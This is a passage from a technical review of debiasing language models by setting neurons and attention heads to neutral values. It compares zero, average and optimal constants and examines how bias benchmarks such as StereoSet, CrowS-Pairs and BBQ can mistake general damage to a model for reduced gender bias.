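| Unedited | 68% | 29% | 3% |
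| Average | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Zero | 47% | 24% | 29% |

Zeroing had by far the larger effect, and it lowered the shares of both genders. Someone who prefers "they" for an unknown person might count this as a success. But zeroing may have damaged the model's ability to produce gendered words in general, and we can't tell from these shares alone whether it did.

The choice between zero and the average sometimes matters much less. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), setting five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero reduced performance on school maths problems by 40.6%, and setting them to the average reduced it by 36.3%. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two settings across a range of grammar tests. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five newer models, including Llama, but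 only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were very close to zero in the newer models, but often not in GPT-2.

The "average" in that experiment was a single number taken over all units in all layers. Positive and negative units cancel out in such a number, so it can be close to zero even if many individual units are not. The result therefore may not mean that the choice no longer matters in modern models. The neurons in Yavuz's experiment belonged to a 2025 model and were far from zero. Researchers probably have to check, for each set of components, whether the two settings agree.

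### Activations outside anything met in training

A fixed value can also put the model into a state that it never reached in training, which researchers call the out-of-distribution problem. This can happen even if the value itself is common. Suppose an edit sets one neuron to its average while the rest of the hidden state still encodes "brother". That combination may never have occurred in training, so the later layers may not have learned to handle it sensibly.

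Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a prediction. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or respond in a way it never did in training. Debiasing aims to delete gender information, and spoofing is an unwanted side effect.

Every fixed constant deletes all the information that the component carried about the prompt, so constants can differ only in how much spoofing they cause. Optimal ablation therefore looks for the constant that does the least damage:

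a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(prediction with the component held at a, original prediction)

Here L is a loss that measures how far the edited prediction is from the original one, and the average is over the prompts of a chosen task. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average and adjust it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. On those prompts, the exact optimum can't do worse than zero or the average, because both are constants and it is the constant with the lowest loss. It also can't do worse than an activation drawn at random without regard to the prompt, because the expected loss from random values is an average of the losses from constants.

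Li and Janson found large differences between these values when they tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss from using the optimal constant was 11% of the loss from using zero and 33% of the loss from using the average. So when a component was replaced with zero or the average, most of the loss came from the replacement value rather than from removing the component.

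Optimal ablation has a drawback for reducing gender bias, because it is designed to preserve the model's original predictions, including the stereotyped ones. The optimal constant reproduces the model's average preference between "he" and "she" on whatever prompts the experimenter chose. Suppose the invented neuron has an activation of 2.0 on half the prompts and −1.0 on the other half, and the loss is the cross-entropy against the original pronoun probabilities. The best constant is then about 0.31, which gives "he" 54%, the average of the original 94% and 14%. If the activation is 2.0 on three quarters of the prompts, the best constant rises to 0.89 and "he" gets 74%.

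A developer could balance the prompts or add a penalty for unequal pronouns. Li and Janson applied their method to finding circuits, locating facts and reading predictions from intermediate layers, so it is not yet clear how well it would work for debiasing.

Moving activations outside their normal range isn't always harmful. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many editing methods often produce activations that diverge from natural ones, but concluded that this can be harmless or harmful, depending on how the network responds. In a model with the design of GPT-2 small, Oskin found that, for a typical prediction, keeping eight well-chosen components active at the current word and zeroing all the other attention channels and feed-forward neurons there left the predicted next word unchanged. Keeping eight random components instead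 never did so in 115 attempts. However, the probabilities of other words can change greatly even when the top word stays the same, and a pronoun ratio depends on those probabilities.

In the grammar experiment, setting the 1% of units most important for a grammar rule to the single average lowered accuracy by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%. Much of the damage apparently depended little on which units were edited, which is a good reason to include random components as a control in any test of a neutral value. Veloso and Schütze warn that both zero and the average have the out-of-distribution problem, and they leave a thorough comparison of settings for biased predictions to future work.

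### "Person" and "they"

A few neurons account for most of the effect of "man" or "woman". A model might similarly have particular components for gender-neutral reference, which would be a natural source of neutral values. Vig and colleagues looked for such components with their test of "person" and "they".

In four GPT-2 models, from the smallest to GPT-2 large, the total effects ranged from 7.5 to 12.5, compared with 97 to 131 for "man" and "woman" in the gendered version of the test. Vig and colleagues then measured indirect effects in GPT-2 medium, using the top 5% of neurons in each layer. These effects were much more even across the layers than those of "man" and "woman", and the researchers concluded that GPT-2 had not learned a distinct and sparse representation of gender-neutral reference.

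The conclusion is plausible, but the test was weak because the models rarely predicted "they", even counting plural uses. An even spread of small effects could mean that GPT-2 had no specialised components for neutral reference, or that it had them but the measure barely detected them.

Newer models were probably trained on more text that uses the singular "they". *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for masculine, feminine and neutral neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It scores each feed-forward neuron on how much more strongly and how much more often the neuron responds to one of these three kinds of sentence than to the other two. On the larger of the paper's two datasets, the selected neurons were heavily concentrated in the first three layers. Llama's neutral neurons also became slightly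 more common in the late layers.

The neutral neurons that You et al. found look like the sparse representation that GPT-2 lacked, but the two results aren't really comparable, because You et al. selected neurons by when they respond, whereas Vig et al. measured their effect on the output. You et al.'s neutral sentences contain words such as "they" and neutral job titles, and early layers mostly represent individual words, so some of the neutral neurons may just detect those words. You et al. acknowledge that the neutral set in particular may include neurons that aren't exclusive to one gender, and keeping only that set active had the intended effect in just one of four tests. Newer models may therefore have neurons that respond to neutral wording, but there is still little evidence that a small set of neurons makes a model refer to people in gender-neutral terms.

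This doesn't rule out values taken from "person" prompts. Using them only requires the gender-carrying components to take an uninformative value when the subject is "person", not a special neutral component. An experimenter can check this by measuring whether the edited model still leans towards "he" or "she".

### Where to apply the value

The same constant can have very different effects at different words and layers. Vig and colleagues intervened at the profession word. In an early enough layer, an edit there can stop attention heads from carrying gender information to the end of the sentence. By a later layer, some of that information may already have moved to "said" or "that". This kind of edit also requires identifying the profession word, which is easy in a template but not in ordinary text.

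Yavuz's edits apply only at the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. This leaves the hidden state of "nurse" intact, so attention heads in later layers can still collect gender information from it. When the model writes a longer text, the edit has to be repeated at every new word.

Applying the value at every position removes the need to identify which word to edit, and a permanent change to the weights usually has the same effect. But it also affects text unrelated to professions. In the LSTM experiments by De Cao and colleagues, editing every word instead of only the profession word reversed the pronoun in all of the examples but disturbed the model's other predictions about eight times as much.

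Choosing which layers to edit involves a similar trade-off. Editing one layer is less intrusive, but later layers can restore or counteract what the edit removed. Ahmad and colleagues changed the influential neurons and examined 81 later components. They found that 68 responded systematically, and 52 of those 68 normally counteracted the neurons. Weakening the original signal also weakens this counteracting effect, so the output changes less than the edited neuron's direct contribution would suggest.

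Early edits also pass through more layers of processing. In Oskin's model, information written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its original direction by the end, compared with up to eight tenths for information written in the last third of the layers. An early edit can still have a large effect because later layers respond to it, but its effect on the pronouns is harder to predict from the value alone.

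Editing all layers makes it harder for the information to return, and You and colleagues override neurons throughout the model. Each neuron then needs its own neutral value, unless that value is zero. An edit in one layer also changes the activations in the next, so an average or midpoint from the unedited model may no longer be typical there. It may be better to edit the layers in order, recomputing the neutral values for each layer after editing the one before it.

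## Measuring bias and general performance together

Damaging a model can lower its bias score, so researchers need to test both gender bias and general performance before and after an edit. All of these tests are incomplete, and an edit that appears to work on one may show no benefit on another.

### Tests of gender bias

The table gives an example item for each of six common tests. The BBQ and résumé items are invented in the style of those tests.

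| Test | Item | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|
| Professions prompts | "The nurse said that", then "he" or "she" | Both pronouns are equally likely |
| WinoBias | "The secretary called the physician and told him [or her] about a new patient" | The model does equally well with either pronoun |
| CrowS-Pairs | "Women can't drive" or "Men can't drive" | The model prefers the stereotype in half of all pairs |
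| StereoSet | "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft", "determined" or "fish" | The model prefers "soft"-type answers to "determined"-type answers half of the time |
| BBQ | "Robert and Donna met at the hospital. Who is the nurse?" | The model answers that it can't tell |
| Paired résumés | The same résumé under the names Emily and Greg | Both get the same rating |

The Professions prompts are the narrowest of the six because they cover only the pronoun after a job title, in a few fixed templates. WinoBias is also limited to occupations, but it tests whether a stereotype interferes with identifying who a pronoun refers to. In the item above, the pronoun can grammatically refer only to the physician, so a system should interpret "her" as accurately as "him".

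Orgad and Belinkov (2022) point out in *Choose Your Lenses* that researchers can score WinoBias in many ways. The original score compares a system's accuracy on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Chintam and colleagues instead counted how often GPT-2 gave the stereotypical version the higher probability. WinoBias scores from different papers can therefore measure different things.

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet cover a much wider range of stereotypes. For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) had crowdworkers in the United States write a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated option for each sentence, and kept an item only if at least three of five other workers agreed on which option was which. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which a model prefers the stereotypical option to the anti-stereotypical one. CrowS-Pairs has a similar score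 for its sentence pairs.

These scores count how often a model prefers the stereotype and ignore how strongly it does so. If an edit reduces the odds in favour of the stereotype on an item from 90:10 to 55:45, the score stays the same, but a change from 51:49 to 49:51 lowers it. A strongly prejudiced model could also score 50 by firmly preferring the stereotype on half of the items and its opposite on the rest.

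The tone of the sentences may also affect the score. A sentiment classifier rated 41% of StereoSet's stereotypes as negative, compared with 33% of its anti-stereotypes. A model that simply favoured negative wording would probably score above 50, so an edit that made the model's language more positive could lower the score without changing what it associates with any group.

BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, scores a model's answers instead of sentence probabilities. A model that always replies "can't tell" would get a perfect score on items like the one about Robert and Donna. The benchmark therefore includes a second version of each item that gives enough information to determine the answer. BBQ is less useful for models like GPT-2 that were never trained to answer questions.

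Paired résumés come closest to testing a decision that could harm someone. Orgad and Belinkov use the example of a system that filters job applications, and measure bias by the gap in true positive rates. If the system selects 75% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women, the gap is 15 points, to women's disadvantage. Because a name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, the test needs several names of each gender. The gap also has to be read alongside general performance, since a system that rejects everyone has a gap of zero.

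### Tests of general performance

The most common performance test is perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model reads the text and predicts each token from the ones before it:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p(actual next token))

A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is sensitive to broad damage but can miss damage that affects only a few tokens. Suppose that one token in 100 is a gendered pronoun, and that an edit halves the probability the model assigns to the correct pronoun every time. The average loss per token, whose exponential is the perplexity, rises by 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, which increases a perplexity of 30 to only 30.2. Small increases are also hard to interpret, because a model that gives "he" and "she" equal odds after "nurse" should predict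 real text slightly worse.

Perplexities from different papers are rarely comparable. For the unedited GPT-2 small, Chintam and colleagues report a perplexity of 23.7, while Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) report 30.2 in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They used different versions of WikiText, so only the change in perplexity within each paper is informative.

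BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The pairs are short, so a model can pass them and still write incoherent paragraphs. The average score can also hide differences between kinds of grammar. When Chintam and colleagues retrained parts of GPT-2, overall BLiMP accuracy fell by 2.0% to 4.6%, but accuracy on gender agreement hardly changed in most versions.

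MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. It can detect lost knowledge, but the model only has to choose a letter, so its score is weak evidence of how well it writes. Very small models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores have almost no room to drop.

StereoSet includes its own performance measure, the language-modelling score (LMS), which is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful option ("soft" or "determined") above the unrelated one ("fish"). An ideal model scores 100 and a random one 50. The comparison is easy, so a model can become much less fluent and still rank "fish" last.

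Of these performance tests, only BLiMP's gender-agreement pairs would reliably show that a model no longer connects "sister" with "she". GKnow and a similar benchmark, DiFair, test for this directly.

### How damage can look like debiasing

A model that picks options at random has an expected stereotype score of 50, which is the ideal value. Any edit that makes a model's choices more random will therefore tend to improve its score. If a model has an SS of 62, and an edit makes it choose at random on half of the items, its expected score is

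0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × 50 = 56

Half of the measured bias has disappeared, although the edit had nothing to do with gender.

Meade and colleagues showed in 2021 that this problem occurs in practice. They applied five debiasing methods to GPT-2 small and measured both bias and performance. The model and most of the methods are now old, but few later papers report so many measures side by side.

| Version of GPT-2 small | SS on StereoSet's gender items | CrowS-Pairs gender score | Perplexity | LMS |
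|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.7 | 56.9 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
| SentenceDebias (subtracts gender directions from activations) | 56.1 | 56.1 | 65.5 | 87.4 |
| INLP (repeatedly removes whatever a classifier uses to detect gender) | 60.2 | 53.4 | 42.5 | 91.6 |
| Self-Debias (lowers the probability of words that a prompt for biased text makes likely) | 60.8 | 56.1 | 31.9 | 89.1 |
| Further training on text with gendered words swapped | 64.0 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 90.4 |
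| Further training with more activations randomly switched off | 63.4 | 57.6 | 37.4 | 90.4 |

SentenceDebias had clearly the best result on StereoSet, but it more than doubled the model's perplexity. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 3.3% to 1.5%. The CrowS-Pairs score barely changed, so much of the StereoSet improvement may come from general damage to the model. Self-Debias improved the StereoSet result much less but did almost no damage to the model.

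The performance measures also conflict. INLP raised perplexity by about 40%, yet StereoSet's LMS went up slightly. Anyone who looked only at StereoSet would have concluded that INLP reduced bias without hurting general performance.

Meade and colleagues also trained the edited models further on GLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding tasks. After this training, the SentenceDebias version averaged 72.6 and the unedited model 73.0. Meade and colleagues suggest that the extra training lets a model relearn what the edit destroyed. A performance test that includes retraining is therefore a poor check on an edit that developers intend to use without retraining.

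Recent experiments on individual neurons show the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. Veloso and Schütze tested Llama on 104 gender items from StereoSet before and after zeroing the 50 neurons. The number of items on which the model preferred the stereotypical word fell from 68 to 63. It preferred the anti-stereotypical word on three more items than before, and the unrelated word on two more. The changes in average probability were not statistically significant.

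In another of their experiments, on Olmo-7B, zeroing five neurons changed which kinds of words were likely after stereotyped subjects. Personal pronouns appeared 308 times among the model's top ten predictions before the edit and 130 times after it, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The ratio of "he" to "she" doesn't measure this shift. A simple safeguard is to report the combined probability of the two pronouns next to their ratio.

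### StereoSet's combined score

Nadeem and colleagues recognised that a model could get a good stereotype score by being bad at language, so they combined the two StereoSet measures into one, called ICAT:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The formula is designed to meet three conditions. An ideal model, with an LMS of 100 and an SS of 50, scores 100. A model that always prefers the stereotype, or always prefers its opposite, scores 0. A random model scores 50.

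Suppose a model has an LMS of 92 and an SS of 62. After an edit, its LMS is 85 and its SS is 55.

before: 92 × 38 / 50 = 69.9

after: 85 × 45 / 50 = 76.5

ICAT rises by 6.6 points even though the model has become worse at language. This may be a reasonable trade, but relying on ICAT means accepting the formula's weighting of bias against language ability. At the starting point, moving SS one point closer to 50 raises ICAT as much as adding 2.4 points of LMS. An edit that brought SS to 50 could lower LMS from 92 to 69.9 without reducing ICAT. Since random choice gives an LMS of 50, the model would have lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

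ICAT offers some protection against rewarding edits that only damage a model, but only if the original bias is moderate. The next table shows what happens to two invented models when an edit makes them choose at random on half the items.

| Model | LMS | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately biased | 92 | 62 | 69.9 |
| The same model, half random | 71 | 56 | 62.5 |
| Strongly biased | 92 | 70 | 55.2 |
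| The same model, half random | 71 | 60 | 56.8 |

The damage lowers the first model's ICAT score but raises the second's. An edit can therefore raise a strongly biased model's ICAT score even if it only makes the model less coherent.

The problem also appears with real data. Combining the SentenceDebias scores from Meade and colleagues gives an ICAT of about 77, up from 68 for the unedited model, even though perplexity more than doubled. These ICAT figures are approximate because the SS covers only the gender items, while the LMS covers the whole test set. ICAT seems useful as a summary only when reported with SS, LMS and a separate measure such as perplexity. D'Souza reports all three StereoSet numbers, so readers can at least see whether a change in ICAT comes from SS or LMS.

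### Faults in the benchmarks, and repairs

The bias tests have problems even when a model is undamaged. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) catalogued pitfalls in several of these benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. One basic concern is that many items don't isolate the stereotype they are meant to test.

Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) repaired some of these items in *French CrowS-Pairs*, while translating the 1,508 English pairs into French. They found 150 faulty pairs, in three groups:

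- In 64 pairs, a second change altered the meaning. "Women always get into situations" was paired with "Men don't always get into situations", so the two sentences differ in both gender and negation.
- In another 64, the two sentences referred to different kinds of bias, such as a man who "was denied because he was poor" and one who was denied because he was white.
- In 22, the wording differed unnecessarily, for example with "pretending" in one sentence and "acting" in the other.

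Névéol and colleagues corrected these pairs in English as well, and Chintam and colleagues used the revised version. When Névéol and colleagues revised the pairs and removed items that were untranslatable or too specific to the United States, the scores of the English models they tested changed little. The faulty pairs evidently didn't cause most of the measured bias, though a small average change doesn't show that the remaining items are valid.

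Some of the remaining items are also questionable because they may not express a relevant bias. Volunteers who judged the French translations found no relevant bias in 18% of cases. One such sentence was "Marie was scared of the spider and shrieked", which may draw on a stereotype about women but could also just describe Marie. A model's preference for this sentence over one about a man is weak evidence of prejudice, even if the grammar is corrected.

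Orgad and Belinkov reviewed how 36 papers, most of them on methods for reducing bias, used the benchmarks. About a third reported only measures of a model's internal representations, and most of the others used three or fewer measures of bias in a task. An improvement inside the model may not carry over to its behaviour. In one of their experiments, the amount of gender information in a model's representations was correlated with its bias in predicting occupations (r² = 0.567) when both measurements used the same biographies. When they measured the representations on WinoBias instead, there was almost no correlation (r² = 0.025).

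Orgad and Belinkov also showed that the make-up of a test set can reverse a conclusion. They took a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies and compared its precision for women and men in each occupation. For nurses, for example, precision is the share of people labelled "nurse" who are nurses. On the original test set, the gap in precision between women and men had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in the occupation. When they balanced the test set by removing biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the correlation for the same classifier was −0.89.

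Repeating biographies in a test set can raise a classifier's precision without any change to the classifier. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60% of male nurses and wrongly labels 1% of other men as nurses. In a test with 10 male nurses and 1,000 other men, 6 of its 16 nurse labels are correct, a precision of 37.5%. If the test repeats the male nurses' biographies until there are 90, then 54 of its 64 nurse labels are correct, and its precision rises to 84%.

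Orgad and Belinkov recommend using balanced test sets and either reporting many metrics or explaining the choice of one. They also suggest keeping one thing fixed, for instance by applying the same metric to several datasets. This is good advice for experiments that set components to neutral values, because results on WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs could differ due to the sentences, the scoring or the edit.

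Even a well-built benchmark can only measure the biases it covers. Meade and colleagues stress that an SS of 50 doesn't show that a model is unbiased. Crowdworkers in North America wrote both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so these benchmarks may miss stereotypes common elsewhere.

### Designing a fair comparison

#### Vary the strength of the edit

An experimenter can vary the strength of an intervention by changing how many neurons are held at a neutral value, or how far each activation is moved toward that value. Measuring bias and performance at several strengths gives a curve for each method. One method is better than another if it leaves less bias for the same loss in performance.

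Testing a debiasing method at only one strength can be misleading. Meade and colleagues found that SentenceDebias removed more bias than Self-Debias on StereoSet but did far more damage to general performance. A weaker version of SentenceDebias might have matched Self-Debias on both measures, or it might have been worse at every strength. Plotting bias against general performance at several strengths could show which. Veloso and Schütze tested two strengths. When they zeroed 10 neurons instead of 50, the number of StereoSet items on which Llama preferred each kind of word didn't change.

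#### Edit random components as a control

If zeroing 50 random neurons lowers the bias score as much as zeroing 50 "gender neurons", the search for gender neurons added nothing. Veloso and Schütze ran this control and found no statistically significant effect from random neurons. This result supports the search, but many random neurons probably have small activations on any given prompt, so zeroing them changes little. A stricter control would choose random neurons from the same layers as the gender neurons, with similar average activations, and repeat the draw many times, since one random set could be unusual.

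Chintam and colleagues retrained 10 random attention heads as a control and compared them with the heads their search methods had selected. Perplexity rose by about 17% in both cases, so the retraining caused the damage, not the choice of heads. On CrowS-Pairs, retraining the selected heads improved the bias score by 3.5% to 4.8%, while retraining the random heads made it 0.2% worse.

On WinoBias, unlike CrowS-Pairs, the random heads improved the score more than the selected heads did, by 1.9% compared with 0.9% to 1.4%, although none of these changes was statistically significant. The selection therefore appeared to work on CrowS-Pairs but not on WinoBias, so a study using only one of them would have reached a conclusion that depended on which it chose. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets capture explicit and implicit forms of bias, which the model may represent differently.

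#### Repeat the experiment and report the uncertainty

Retraining depends on random choices such as the order of the data, so Chintam and colleagues ran each version with five seeds. CrowS-Pairs results varied much more across seeds after retraining the full model than after retraining only the heads selected by DiffMask+. Zeroing a fixed set of neurons is deterministic, but the search that selected them may involve randomness, and the choice of test sentences does.

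Many of the test sets are small. With 104 items, a score near 50 has a 95% margin of error of almost 10 points. With the 321 gender pairs in the enlarged English CrowS-Pairs, the margin is about 5.5 points. Comparing the same items before and after an edit is more precise, particularly if the paper reports how many items changed in each direction. D'Souza's edit to GPT-2 small produced a net change of only about five items out of 4,229, which is too small to count as evidence of debiasing.

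#### Test on new data

An edit can overfit to the prompts that researchers used to find the components. Chintam and colleagues used the Professions prompts to find attention heads to edit, and every version they tested on those prompts improved, including the one with randomly chosen heads. They also tested on CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, where the results were less favourable.

Holding back random sentences for testing isn't enough if the same professions and templates appear in both sets. StereoSet avoids part of this problem by using different groups and professions in its development and test sets. A gender experiment could similarly use half of the professions and a few templates to find components, then test the edit on the other professions in differently worded sentences. The neutral value and the strength of the edit should also be chosen using the first set, because choosing them by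 their test results would make the edit look better than it is.

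## Setting neurons and attention heads to neutral values

Researchers who set components to a neutral value usually choose zero. Their experiments differ mainly in how they select the components, and that choice can determine whether an edit barely harms the model or ruins it.

### The procedure

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Score each component by how much it contributes to gendered predictions.
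2. Select the components with the highest scores, either a fixed number of them or all those above a threshold.
3. Hold their activations at a neutral value while the model runs, or make the equivalent change to the weights.
4. Run the edited model on test sentences and record its word probabilities or the text it generates.
5. Compare its bias and general performance with those of the unedited model, and ideally with those of a model with edits to the same number of random components.

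*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) gives an example of a neuron that such a search might select. The neuron's activation was 3.39 on "A woman works as a" and 0.14 on "A man works as a", and the words it promotes most strongly are all professions. Setting it to the midpoint, about 1.77, would change its activation on both sentences. Setting it to zero would mostly affect the sentence about a woman, giving it nearly the same activation that the sentence about a man already has.

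### Neurons scored by gradients

De Cao and colleagues used learned replacement values instead of zero. They counted an edit as successful whenever the pronoun ratio crossed 1 by any amount, so a successful edit could leave the model equally biased in the other direction.

When De Cao and colleagues edited units at a single word, most units changed little at later words. They suggest that the selected units trigger a memory of gender, which the model then stores elsewhere. If so, holding these units at a neutral value later in the sentence might have little effect.

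*The Devil is in the Neurons* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the gradient score that Gamboa and colleagues later adapted. Liu and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. With prompts such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___", they measured how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the gap between the probabilities of "female" and "male". They then zeroed every neuron whose score was at least 20% of the highest score.

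In BERT, the gender prompts selected an average of 1.09 neurons, while the ethnicity prompts selected 14.57. The threshold is a fifth of the highest score, so a count of one means that no other neuron reached it.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with a cruder one that zeroes every neuron important for predicting either group. The table gives the results on StereoSet, where the ideal SS is 50 and the ideal LMS is 100.

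| Model | Neurons set to zero | SS | LMS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 56.9 | 87.3 | 75.2 |
| BERT | Those that widen the gap | 52.8 | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| BERT | Those important for either group | 51.0 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| RoBERTa | None | 62.5 | 91.7 | 68.9 |
| RoBERTa | Those that widen the gap | 57.4 | 91.4 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa | Those important for either group | 53.8 | 30.6 | 28.3 |

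Zeroing the neurons that widen the gap moved SS 60% of the way to 50 in BERT and 40% of the way in RoBERTa, and LMS fell by less than one point. The cruder method brought SS even closer to 50 but lowered LMS to about 31, which means the edited models preferred the nonsense word in more than two thirds of comparisons. Random choice would give an LMS of 50. The cruder method also removes neurons that help to predict both "female" and "male", even though these neurons may barely affect the gap between the two words.

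These are some of the best results for zeroing neurons, but the scores cover all of StereoSet's categories, so they don't show how much of the improvement concerns gender. A small drop in LMS also doesn't rule out damage to fluency.

Liu and colleagues also tested random neurons in FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained to be less biased. On gender prompts with negative adjectives, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the gap by 23% and doubling their activations increased it by 29%, while changing random neurons had little effect. The prompts were of the same kind as those used to find the neurons, so the experiment tests the search method more than it tests debiasing.

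Gamboa and colleagues applied the method to newer chat models and got more mixed results, which the table shows for each model. The bias score covers more than gender and comes from BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer.

| Model | BBQ bias score | Accuracy on knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
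| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

Llama had by far the largest fall in bias and the largest loss of accuracy. On four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, it lost more than a third of its lead over guessing. A model that picks one of the two people at random also gets the ideal BBQ score of zero, so some of Llama's fall in bias could come from general damage to the model.

Models that follow instructions pose another problem, because a neuron's score may depend on how a request is worded. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) averages each neuron's score over several wordings of an instruction. It also distinguishes a neuron's contribution to bias in the current reply from influence carried over from earlier in the conversation. *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-Following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination* (Yang et al., 2024), another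 example cited by You et al., removes bias-related neurons while the model runs.

Zeroing neurons may reduce performance less in a model used for narrow tasks. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) reports that suppressing a small set of neurons reduced stereotypes with minimal impact on software-engineering tasks. It leaves tests on models that generate text or follow instructions to future work.

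### Gender neurons and general neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, offer an explanation for why some selections are so destructive. They traced how Llama-7B continues "The nurse is a" with "woman" and "The guard is a" with "man", and found two kinds of influential neuron. One kind, which they call gender neurons, responds differently to the two professions. The table shows the activations of four gender neurons, with the midpoints added. The attention neuron is a single number inside an attention head.

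| Neuron | "The guard is a" | "The nurse is a" | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, layer 11 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Feed-forward, layer 14 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Attention, layer 18 | 0.38 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| Feed-forward, layer 20 | −0.03 | 1.09 | 0.53 |

Zero is almost exactly the midpoint for the attention neuron, but for the layer 20 neuron it is almost the same as the value for "guard". That neuron promotes words such as "herself", "mother" and "woman", so zeroing it would stop it from promoting "woman" after "nurse" but barely change the prediction after "guard". Averages over many professions could give different midpoints, but zero is not equally neutral for all four neurons.

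General neurons, the other kind, have very large activations at the start token, a marker the model places before every text. The start token can't receive information from later words, so a neuron's activation there is the same whether the text is about a nurse or a guard. General neurons still score highly in a search for gender bias because they raise the probability of common words, including "man" and "woman". Searching over more sentences doesn't filter them out, since two still ranked in the top ten over 1,000 sentences.

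Zeroing those two neurons reduced Llama-7B's accuracy on a reading test from 63.5% to 31.5%, and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. When Yu and Ananiadou gave the edited model "3+5=", it answered 1 instead of 8. The activation of a later neuron that promotes "eight" had fallen from 3.79 to 0.48, so the damage had spread to later layers. Like the nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, these two supply something the model always depends on. Holding them at their usual start-token value instead of at zero would have changed nothing at that token.

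Yu and Ananiadou designed a selection method to avoid such neurons. They collect 150 high-scoring candidates and exclude those that act mainly at the start token. They then zero the candidates one at a time, measure the effect on gendered sentences and on arithmetic, and choose 50 neurons to edit. These are about 0.01% of the 483,328 neurons they count in Llama-7B, including those in attention heads.

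The next table compares this method with three simpler ways of choosing 50 neurons in the same model. The gender gap measures how differently the model predicts the male and female versions of a sentence, and a lower value is better.

| How the 50 neurons were chosen | ICAT | Gender gap | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Yu and Ananiadou's method | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
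| Direct effect on word scores | 59.1 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Largest activations | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| Estimated direct and indirect effects, unfiltered | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |

The model with by far the highest ICAT score performs very poorly on reading and arithmetic. It scores 28.5% on the reading test, which is close to guessing because each question has four options. The gender gap can be just as misleading as the ICAT score. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing the neurons with the largest activations reduced the gap from 1.02 to 0.08, but it also reduced arithmetic accuracy from 55% to zero.

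Yu and Ananiadou's own method had modest benefits and did little harm to general performance. Across five models, ICAT rose by between 0 and 3.1 points and the gender gap shrank by 6% to 19%. The largest drop on any performance test was 2.5 points, for Llama-3-8B on school science questions. In the other four models, no test score fell by more than 0.7 points. The arithmetic results are less informative because the selection method had already used arithmetic, but not the reading or science questions, to reject harmful neurons.

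### Masculine, feminine and neutral neurons

You et al. used zeroing to control gendered language rather than to reduce stereotypes. They had identified masculine, feminine and neutral neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and they asked each model to rewrite sentences in one of these three forms without changing the meaning. While the model wrote, they applied a keep-only mask, which switches off the neurons for the other two forms. For a feminine rewrite, the mask switches off the masculine and neutral neurons and leaves everything else active.

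They then counted gendered terms in the output, using lists of 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms. If the mask works as intended, the share of target terms should stay about the same or rise, and the other two shares should fall. The table shows how each share changed from the same model without a mask, in percentage points of all words, on the larger of their two datasets.

| Model | Target | Masculine terms | Feminine terms | Neutral terms |
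|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Feminine | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Masculine | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Neutral | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
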